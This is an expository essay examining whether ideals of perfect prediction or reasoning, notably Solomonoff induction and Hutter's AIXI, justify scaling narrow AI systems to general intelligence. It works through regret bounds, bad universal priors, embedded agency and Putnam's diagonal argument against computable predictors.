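# Do ideals of perfect prediction or perfect reasoning justify scaling narrow systems to general intelligence?

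## The argument and its four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent at most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow systems do one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out narrow in this sense because pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, consists only of predicting the next piece of a text. AI researchers have long asked how to get from a narrow system to a general one. One answer is scaling, which means keeping the same method but using more computation, more data and a larger model.

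One argument for scaling starts from an ideal system that predicts everything as well as the facts allow. It could predict the result of a chemistry experiment or continue a half-finished proof, and where chance plays a part it would give the right odds. Defenders of the argument find it hard to see what such a system would lack. A language model also predicts, though only text and only fairly well, and its predictions improve when its developers enlarge it. Defenders conclude that a large enough language model will be generally intelligent. A similar argument about reasoning holds that a system that drew every valid conclusion would be generally intelligent, that some existing program draws a few, and that scaling that program is therefore the way to reach general intelligence.

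Written out, with X standing for prediction or for reasoning, the inference has four premises.

1. *Sufficiency.* A system that did X perfectly would be generally intelligent.
2. *Approximation.* The narrow system at hand does X imperfectly, and so is an approximation to the ideal in a sense that matters.
3. *Improvement.* More computation, data and model size will reduce the system's error far enough, with resources that people can obtain.
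4. *Transfer.* As the error falls, ability spreads beyond the narrow task, and soon enough to matter.

The conclusion that scaling the narrow system will produce general intelligence follows only if all four premises hold, and simple cases show what goes wrong when one fails. Chess programs play far better than any person, but even a perfect chess player does not need to know anything beyond the board, so perfection at chess is not sufficient for general intelligence. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but no part of it keeps time, and it is not a rough version of an accurate clock in any useful sense.

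*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum essay, describes a program that shows why the improvement premise has to mention resources. The program stores its training text in a table. If a passage is in the table, the program predicts whatever followed it before. Otherwise, it treats every continuation as equally likely. With enough text and storage, its predictions would eventually reach the ideal, where they are as good as the randomness in language permits. But nobody could gather that much text, and nobody expects to build AGI this way.

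The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, disagreed with the enthusiasts about transfer. The post, an unfinished draft that nost published while no longer endorsing all of it, lays out the case for scaling in four points of its own. First, loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, will keep falling as developers add computation and data. Second, it could fall until only the true randomness of text remains. Third, a model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities. Fourth, falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. nost accepted the first three points but rejected the fourth, because a result about the limit doesn't show how quickly models improve on the way there. The trend in loss is important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources, but it has no practical importance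 if the gain takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. Most of the abilities people care about might also appear only with the last reduction in loss, which could be so small that measuring it would take vastly larger test sets.

"Transfer" can also mean two things, which *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* distinguishes. A fully trained model might do general tasks when a user asks, or it might only contain the parts of a general intelligence, which engineers would still have to extract and put to use after the scaling is finished. The second claim is weaker and easier to believe.

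An ideal by itself supports only the sufficiency premise. A proof that a perfect predictor would behave intelligently does not establish anything about a particular language model, a budget or the order in which abilities will appear. The essayist gwern, a defender of scaling, recognized this limit in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), calling the case from ideal prediction logically impeccable but also "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction", and grouping it with other methods that solve AI in theory but need computers bigger than the universe. The performance of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced that year, changed gwern's mind. That performance is evidence about improvement and transfer, and it would still be evidence if nobody had thought of the ideal.

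Whether perfect prediction is even sufficient for intelligence depends on what the system predicts. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that perfectly predicting a list of random numbers would involve no intelligence. A perfect predictor of web pages would reproduce their errors along with their truths. The premise is most plausible when "everything" is taken literally, and anyone who applies it to web text has to explain why web text is rich enough.

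If one of the premises is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion might still be true for some other reason. For example, someone could use observed trends to argue for scaling without appealing to the ideal, but that would be a separate argument with a different burden of proof.

### The two versions

The prediction version and the reasoning version share a form but differ in nearly everything that fills it.

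| | Prediction | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Give probabilities to what comes next | Draw conclusions that follow from given information |
| Ideal | The best probabilities that the evidence allows, for everything | Every valid conclusion and no invalid one |
| System to scale | A language model in pretraining | A program that deduces from stored facts, or a language model in training on problems with checkable answers |
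| Error | Log loss | Wrong answers and missed conclusions |
| What has to spread | Skill at continuing text, to research, planning and other work | Skill at proofs, puzzles and code, to tasks that no program can check |

Advocates of scaling language models, such as gwern, have held the prediction version. The reasoning version goes back to logic-based AI, the programme of building intelligence from stored statements and rules of deduction. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* briefly states the reasoning version to criticise it. According to this version, facts about the world, ways to learn more facts and ways to attain goals can all be written as logical statements, so building AI is a matter of encoding enough of them.

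A newer form of the reasoning version relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check and rewards it for correct ones. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues that such training can carry a system past human ability where a reliable judge exists. One bet, which is the transfer premise again, is that the resulting skill will generalise to other areas or help to invent methods that work there.

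### What "general intelligence" means

One of many definitions of general intelligence is competence across most cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar definition, on which an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper splits cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system with full marks in mathematics and none elsewhere would score 10%. On a definition like this, excellence at one task brings general intelligence only if the ability spreads to other tasks.

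The words "including unfamiliar ones" are there to address a weakness in definitions based on breadth. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that a very large collection of narrow skills could nearly meet such a definition without having what the definition was meant to capture.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a system that has many skills but learns slowly scores badly. The choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. A definition based on performance supported the claim, but definitions based on human-style ability tests and skill acquisition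 did not. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and presents it as a demonstration rather than a validated result, but it gives reason to doubt that better systems alone will settle the dispute.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. They argue that human generality is an illusion, because people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and do not notice the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time,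 memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They may well be right about humans, but the scaling argument can still hold. If "general" means roughly the human range, the sufficiency premise is easier to establish, because an ideal that could handle every kind of task would handle the human ones too. A harder problem is that the human range has no clear boundary. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes that people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and that the comparison has no standard set of tasks or limit on resources. Two careful observers could therefore disagree about whether a system near the boundary had reached general intelligence.

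### Scoring predictions

Here, a prediction is a set of probabilities, one for each thing that might happen next, adding up to 1. The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Base-2 logarithms give the penalty in bits. If the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gave 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1 and infinite for a probability of zero. Logarithms to base e give the same penalty in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

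A language model scores a whole text by working through its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the losses add up. A model that gives probability 1/2 to the first token and 1/8 to the second gives the pair 1/16, a loss of 4 bits. Pretraining commonly minimises the average of this sum over the training text, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) sets out. As an example, gwern considers a predictor that has learned nothing about text and gives equal probability to each of the 256 values that a character's byte can take. Its loss is 8 bits per character, and learning only how common each letter is reduces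 that to about 5.

Even a perfect predictor usually has some loss, called the irreducible entropy, because the data are partly random. Suppose that in some town it rains on three days out of four, at random. A forecaster who says 75% every day has an average loss of 0.81 bits a day, which is the irreducible entropy. Saying 50% every day raises the average to 1 bit, and saying 90% raises it to about 0.94, so overconfidence also increases the loss. Scaling has to remove only the loss above the irreducible entropy.

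### Computable ideals and approximations

Something is computable if some computer program can work it out and always finishes, however long that takes. Some well-defined quantities are not computable, such as the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Running every shorter program to see whether any prints the text doesn't work, because some of them run forever and no general procedure can identify which.

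The two best-known ideals behind the prediction version are uncomputable as well. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all the programs that could have produced the data, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, extends this method to choosing actions. No machine can run either, so a real system can at best approximate them.

"Approximation" is ambiguous here, because a system can be close to an ideal in its score, its method or its abilities. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) reserves "approximation" for an inexact description of a target and "idealization" for a second system whose properties describe the target inexactly. He warns that systems reached by a limiting process can have unexpected properties. For example, every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is less than 1, but the limit is 1. Similarly, a fact about the perfect predictor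 need not be even roughly true of the predictors that approach it.

Researchers disagree about whether language models meet the approximation premise in the demanding sense, which requires them to share the ideal's method. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs. Zenil and colleagues reply that the training objective only fits the probabilities found in the data and does not weight programs.

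A crude version of an ideal can lack the ideal's power. A perfect copy of a door key opens the door, but a copy with only four of its five cuts right does not, and filing the last cut closer to the right depth makes no difference until it is within the lock's tolerance. This example does not prove that prediction or reasoning works the same way. A rough street map, by contrast, already gets a visitor to the right neighbourhood, and each added detail helps a bit more. Nor does the example prove that crude copies stay useless, since a locksmith can file the key until it works, which happens well short of perfection.

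## Why perfect prediction might be enough: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Defending the sufficiency premise requires an exact account of what a perfect predictor would be. Ray Solomonoff published one in 1964. His predictor starts with no special knowledge of its subject and learns from the data alone. In the basic version, bits (0s and 1s) arrive one at a time, and the predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of the next bit. Bits are enough because computers can store text, pictures and measurements as bits. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* also extends the main results to any finite alphabet.

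### Mixing every computable hypothesis

The construction begins with an infinite list of hypotheses, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to every finite sequence of bits, and the list includes every such rule that a computer program can compute. For example, one hypothesis is that the bits come from tosses of a fair coin, and another is that they are the binary digits of pi. The hypotheses can all be put in a single list because each program is a finite string of symbols.

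Each hypothesis then gets a positive starting weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Solomonoff gave more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. If K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis μ, is the length in bits of its shortest program, then its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

The predictor mixes the hypotheses by taking a weighted sum. The probability that it gives to a whole sequence x is

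ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

and its probability that the next bit is 1, after it has seen x, is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This division also takes care of learning. It has the same effect as multiplying each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest bit and then rescaling the weights, which is Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predict badly lose weight to those that predict well.

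Solomonoff also described the predictor using a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. If the machine is given random bits as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) sets out a theorem that both descriptions yield the same predictors, provided the list of hypotheses also includes programs that stall, printing a few bits and then nothing more. Because programs can stall, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than 1. The method is uncomputable, for reasons that go back to an argument by Hilary Putnam, but its guarantees are easy to prove.

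### What the mixture guarantees

Regret is how much more total log loss one predictor suffers than another on the same sequence. The mixture's regret against any hypothesis on its list is at most −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is the starting weight of that hypothesis. The proof begins with the observation that no term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)

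Mathematicians call this property domination. The total log loss of a predictor on x is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to x as a whole, and so

regret = −log ξ(x) + log μᵢ(x) = −log [ξ(x)/μᵢ(x)] ≤ −log wᵢ

The bound holds for every sequence of every length, and it does not assume that any of the hypotheses is true.

Suppose the list has only three hypotheses. The first, with weight 1/2, is that the bits are tosses of a fair coin. The second, with weight 1/4, is that every bit is 0. The third, with weight 1/1024, is that the bits repeat the pattern 001 forever. If the third is true, the mixture starts out heavily biased against it, but this bias adds at most −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits of extra loss in total, however long the sequence runs. The exact limit is slightly lower because the three weights add up to only 769/1024. Rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the weight of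 the true hypothesis to 1/769, so the extra loss is at most log₂ 769, or about 9.59 bits.

| Bits seen | Fair coin | All 0s | Repeating 001 | Total extra loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 33.2% | 66.5% | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 3.56 |
| 9 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 8.59 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0% | 99.95% | 9.59 |

The first two bits are 0, so the all-0s hypothesis becomes more probable. The third bit is a 1, which refutes that hypothesis and causes the largest loss. After that, the coin hypothesis gives each bit a probability of 1/2 while the true hypothesis gives it 1, so each bit doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. Nearly all the loss comes in the first dozen bits.

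A related result, the consistency theorem, is that if one of the hypotheses generates the sequence, then with probability 1 the mixture's probabilities for the next bit converge to the true ones. "With probability 1" excludes freak cases, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever. Sterkenburg derives the theorem from domination and a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The source does not have to be stable or simple in any statistical sense. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that convergence holds even when the future differs from the past, since a hypothesis can describe how things will change.

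Solomonoff also bounded the total error. The error of each prediction is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives his result that the sum of these errors over infinitely many predictions is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2. For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. When the source involves no chance, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the number of outright mistakes is also of the order of K(μ).

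These results are the best support for the sufficiency premise. If some program could reproduce a chemist's forecasts of experiments, the mixture's total loss on any series of experiments would exceed the chemist's by at most a fixed number of bits. The same would hold for a translator or a stockbroker, and nobody would have to tell the mixture about chemistry, languages or markets. Sterkenburg notes that the consistency theorem requires nature to be computable, which is hard to establish. The regret bound requires only that the rival predictors be computable, and any method that people could write down as an algorithm qualifies.

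But the fixed number can be enormous. If the shortest program for the chemist were a billion bits long, the guarantee would allow a billion bits of extra loss, which might be more than all the experiments ever done could reveal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point about mistakes. When the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors. The theorems therefore describe what happens after enough observations, and the number needed may be very large.

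### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A good predictor can also compress data, by a method called arithmetic coding. The sender and the receiver run the same predictor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next bit, keeps the part for the bit that actually came, and repeats the process inside that part. The width p of the final interval equals the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. The sender transmits a number inside this interval, which takes at most about −log₂ p + 2 bits, so the length of the compressed file is within about two bits of the predictor's total log loss. The receiver makes the same divisions and uses the number to recover the sequence. In the example above, a million bits of the pattern 001 would shrink to about a dozen bits, if the receiver knew where to stop.

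A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If it encodes x in L bits, it implicitly gives x a probability of about 2 to the power −L. Better compression therefore means lower log loss, and vice versa. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* uses this equivalence to get from a language model's training loss to the length of a program that reproduces a text.

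Advocates often add that Solomonoff induction explains why simple theories deserve more trust, because the mixture gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Sterkenburg is sceptical. A program is short only in a particular code, just as a sequence is probable only under a particular distribution. The guarantees also come from domination, which requires only that every hypothesis has positive weight. A mixture that gave long programs more weight than short ones over any finite stretch of the list would still converge. Simplicity affects the size of the constants, but the theorems do not show that the world favours simple programs.

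The choice of universal machine also affects the constants, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. But any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a translation program, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). For prediction, a bad choice of machine therefore delays Solomonoff induction but doesn't stop it from learning.

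### Adding actions and rewards

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, which interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. The hypotheses are now computable environments, which give probabilities to percepts when supplied with the agent's actions. The mixture ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the weighted probability of a series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions. For an agent that acts until cycle m, the decision rule is

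aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

AIXI works like a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. At each of its own turns, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward (max). At each of the environment's turns, it averages over everything that might happen, weighting each possibility by the probability the mixture gives it (Σ). Argmax means the action that achieves the maximum.

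The rule can make exploration worthwhile. Suppose that a left box always gives a reward of 0.6, while a right box gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. An agent with one turn should open the left box, since 0.6 is more than the right box's average of 0.5. An agent with ten turns should open the right box first. Half the time it will get a total of 10, and otherwise it will get nothing on the first turn and then 5.4 from the left box over the other nine. That averages 7.7, compared with 6 for opening the left box every time. AIXI makes this kind of calculation over all computable environments.

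Hutter made large claims for the result. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he said he had strong arguments that the agent "behaves optimal in any computable environment". In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he called it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and outlined how it could solve problems of prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning. He named its uncomputability as the major drawback. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still presents AIXI as apparently the first complete theory of an optimal agent in an unknown computable environment. Shane Legg and Hutter also proposed a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward across all computable environments, using Solomonoff-style weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by definition,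 because it maximises that same average.

### Prediction without a goal

The predictor only gives probabilities. It cannot rank outcomes by desirability, so it cannot recommend an action. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that has the same mixture, and so starts from the same predictions, but chooses actions to minimize its expected reward. This agent gets the lowest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI's high score must therefore depend partly on its goal and planning, which Solomonoff induction does not supply.

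This may not be a serious problem for the scaling argument. A person with a perfect predictor could ask what a brilliant engineer would do next and then do it, or ask what would follow from each of several plans and pick the best. The person would supply the goal and the predictor most of the competence. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a forum post that defends the theory, also treats goals as a separate part. In the discussion below the post, its writer says that AIXI's use of rewards is a product of its time, and that a wide class of other goals could replace them. Choosing a goal that fits human values would remain as hard as before. But if general intelligence means competence rather than good or independent motives, the premise can survive the lack of a goal.

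Planning is a harder case because a plan depends on predictions about actions the agent may never take, while log loss only scores predictions about what actually happens. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that even a learned predictor with zero excess loss has to match the ideal only in situations that its training data covered, and could predict anything elsewhere. An agent that plans with such a predictor searches for actions with good predicted results, so it will favor untested actions for which the predictor is too optimistic. Suwandi also proves that the error in a plan's predicted value is at most the chance that the plan leads into poorly covered situations, plus a term that shrinks as the training error does. Low loss is therefore informative about the agent's decisions if the agent rarely enters such situations, but low loss doesn't guarantee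 that it will rarely enter them.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI still has this difficulty, even though its mixture covers every computable environment and every action. Their results concern the prior, the set of starting weights, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, such as "always do nothing". It then adds an environment that behaves as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, after the first departure. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior. With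 rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects less than ε from any departure, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than ε.

Experience can't correct the error while the agent obeys, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probabilities to everything the agent sees. No observation can therefore shift weight from one to the other. The agent could find out whether hell exists only by disobeying, and it has calculated that disobeying is not worth the risk. In the example of the two boxes, the agent could open the left box forever without finding out that the right one gives a larger reward.

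The regret bound shows that this would have little effect on the agent's predictions. Let ε be 1/512. The ordinary mixture then keeps a weight of 1/1024, so on any series of actions and percepts the dogmatic predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than the ordinary one's, the same penalty as in the three-hypothesis example. Yet the agent will do nothing forever if that is the policy and it yields slightly more than 1/512 of the maximum reward. The data correct a predictor's bad prior after a limited extra loss, but an agent's prior can prevent it from ever collecting the data.

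Leike and Hutter show that with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI would get only a third of the bits right in a game that rewards correct predictions, which is worse than guessing at random. They also show that the choice of universal machine can bring AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure arbitrarily close to the minimum, or make "do nothing" score almost as high as any policy can. They also consider an *indifference prior*, which makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

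Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones. For any two different policies, some environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second forever, starting when they first act differently. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its merits depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

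One of several possible repairs is to exclude the offending machines as unnatural, since nobody would choose a programming language in which the shortest programs describe hell. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for one by asking which machines are easiest for other machines to imitate, but his procedure gave no stable result. We could instead require a short translation to some standard machine, but we would still have to justify the choice of standard.

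Another repair makes the agent explore more than AIXI would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this and approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whichever universal machine is used. Its exploration can be reckless, because it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to reduce its reward severely. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, since every policy is optimal once nothing the agent does can help. AIXI itself does better in restricted settings. With a horizon of one step, it succeeds at predicting sequences because the threat of future punishment cannot affect its choices. Some Bayesian agents also eventually act optimally in environments where no mistake is permanent.

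No agent could do well in every environment. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to permanent reward and the right door to permanent punishment, and in another the doors are swapped. The two are indistinguishable until the agent chooses a door, so an agent that doesn't already know which one it is in has to gamble, as a person would. It would be unfair to call AIXI unintelligent for losing that gamble, though the dogmatic agent's refusal to try anything is a different kind of failure.

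The sufficiency premise is therefore safest when "perfect prediction" means knowing the true probabilities of what would follow from every possible action. Given a goal and unlimited planning, an agent with that knowledge acts optimally, because the optimal action is by definition the one with the best true prospects. Solomonoff's theorems guarantee only accurate prediction of the sequence that actually arrives. Likewise, AIXI learns the value of its own policy but not, in general, the value of the alternatives.

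### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real machine is part of the world, and physical events can damage or alter it. AIXI gives zero probability to the hypothesis that its own computation takes place inside the environment, so critics say a direct approximation of it might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it.

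*responses to all criticisms of aixi* defends AIXI partly on empirical grounds. People thought of their minds as separate from their bodies for thousands of years and still avoided falling rocks, perhaps because evolution had given them pain. Many people also expect language models to become generally intelligent, although their usual training does not address the problem either. The post also argues that an agent which noticed outside interference with its actions could learn that the environment affects how reliably its body carries them out. It expects a small modification of AIXI to fix or at least patch the problem. An earlier title promised rebuttals to nearly all criticisms, but it was withdrawn as "a drastic overstatement". The post now accepts that many of the criticisms are roughly correct, but considers them not formal enough.

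Wyeth and Hutter set out to formalize them. They studied the most direct way to put the agent into its own model: treating actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicting all of it with Solomonoff's mixture. They call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*, and they tested its predictor on a very simple environment where each percept copies the action just taken. AIXI's usual mixture learns this quickly whatever the actions are, because "the percept copies the action" is one of its hypotheses and the regret bound applies. But for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never settles on the right prediction, and its total loss on the percepts grows without limit.

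The joint mixture has to predict the actions as well as the percepts, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it is wrong about the percepts. If the actions follow no computable pattern, no hypothesis in the mixture fits the whole sequence, and the guarantees no longer hold. This is a particular worry for AIXI, because computing its choices is harder than computing any of the hypotheses it considers.

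Wyeth and Hutter note that their result assumes an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never pick such a sequence itself, so we don't yet know whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. They also partly fixed the problem by rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that those for the next bit always add up to 1. The predictor then learns every computable environment that involves no chance, even against an adversary. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open.

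A more thorough repair uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it to expand AIXI's list of hypotheses to include worlds containing agents like AIXI itself. The agent can then predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this resolves the problems they identified. A related design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own policy along with the environment, and needs an optimal policy to be among those it considers.

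Meulemans and colleagues extended this approach to agents that consider hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. With a reflective oracle, the true universe is among these hypotheses, so several such agents can predict one another consistently, even though each prediction depends on the others. The agents also use what they learn about themselves to predict others. Two agents that run similar programs take less code to describe together than two unrelated ones, so a mixture that favours short programs assigns a higher probability to similar agents behaving alike.

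This affects what the agents do as well as what they predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it brings about, and since neither player's choice causes the other's, it recommends defection. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had chosen, which is cooperation, since the copy will choose the same way. Meulemans and colleagues argue that their agents reason evidentially and are rational to do so, though causal decision theory is more orthodox. The two theories recommend different actions even when the agent is certain that the copy's choice will match its own, so even perfect prediction of the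 copy does not settle which action is intelligent.

The repaired agents are still idealisations. Wyeth and Hutter see an advantage in the reflective version because a program can approach a suitable oracle's answers in the limit, which no one has shown for exact AIXI. But the reflective agent still has unlimited computation at every step. They consider this its serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

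## What computable approximations keep and lose

Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable pattern, but no machine can run it. Programs can approximate it, and the approximation premise requires such a program to keep enough of the mixture's power to matter. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern, so any such program must lose some of that power.

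### A pattern that defeats the predictor

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to write down rules for learning from evidence, much as logicians write down rules for deduction. Putnam's proof was somewhat complicated, but Sterkenburg gives a version only a few lines long.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of bits on which its regret grows without limit. Each bit in the sequence is the value to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 1 if the two values are tied. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor and comparing the two probabilities. Since these add up to 1, the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. It therefore loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that gave each correct bit a probability of 1 would lose nothing.

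A program that can only approximate a probability may be unable to tell whether it is exactly 1/2 or slightly more, so in the proof Suwandi computes each probability to within 1/8. The predictor then gives each actual bit a probability of at most 5/8 and loses at least 0.68 bits a step, which is still enough for the regret to grow forever.

The defeating pattern can be very simple. After n bits, Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next bit is 1 as (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2). For this rule, Putnam's construction runs as follows.

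| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

Laplace's rule never learns the simple alternating pattern in the sequence 101010… because it counts the ones and ignores their order. Over the first 100 bits, its total loss is about 103 bits, slightly worse than the 100 bits lost by predicting 50% every time.

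We could patch the rule by mixing it, half and half, with the hypothesis that the bits alternate 1010…. The patched predictor learns the alternating sequence almost at once. But running the construction again on the patched predictor produces 01 followed by 1010… forever, which the predictor never learns. Further patches don't help, because even a program that adds infinitely many of them is still a computable predictor, with a defeating sequence of its own.

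A computable mixture still obeys the regret bound for every hypothesis on its list, by the same one-line proof as Solomonoff's. However, the list no longer contains every computable hypothesis.

How much this matters for general intelligence depends on which patterns are missing. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, Putnam's theorem applies to people too, so it can't show that machines must fall short of us. The construction also requires someone to repeat all of the predictor's computation, which may be extensive, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent in a guessing game might do that with a copy of the predictor, but we have no reason to expect the weather to do so. The failure of Laplace's rule is more worrying, because the world might easily produce the pattern it misses.

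### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

No computable predictor learns everything, and a short one cannot even learn every pattern of moderate complexity. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Complexity again means the length of the shortest program. Legg's predictors name a single value for the next bit instead of giving probabilities, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it.

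The proof reuses Putnam's idea and keeps track of program lengths. Suppose the predictor's shortest program is k bits long. A second program can run the predictor, output the opposite of its prediction, and repeat. This program is k + c bits long, where c is a small number that is the same for every predictor. Its output has complexity at most k + c, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong. So for a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n, k + c must be greater than n.

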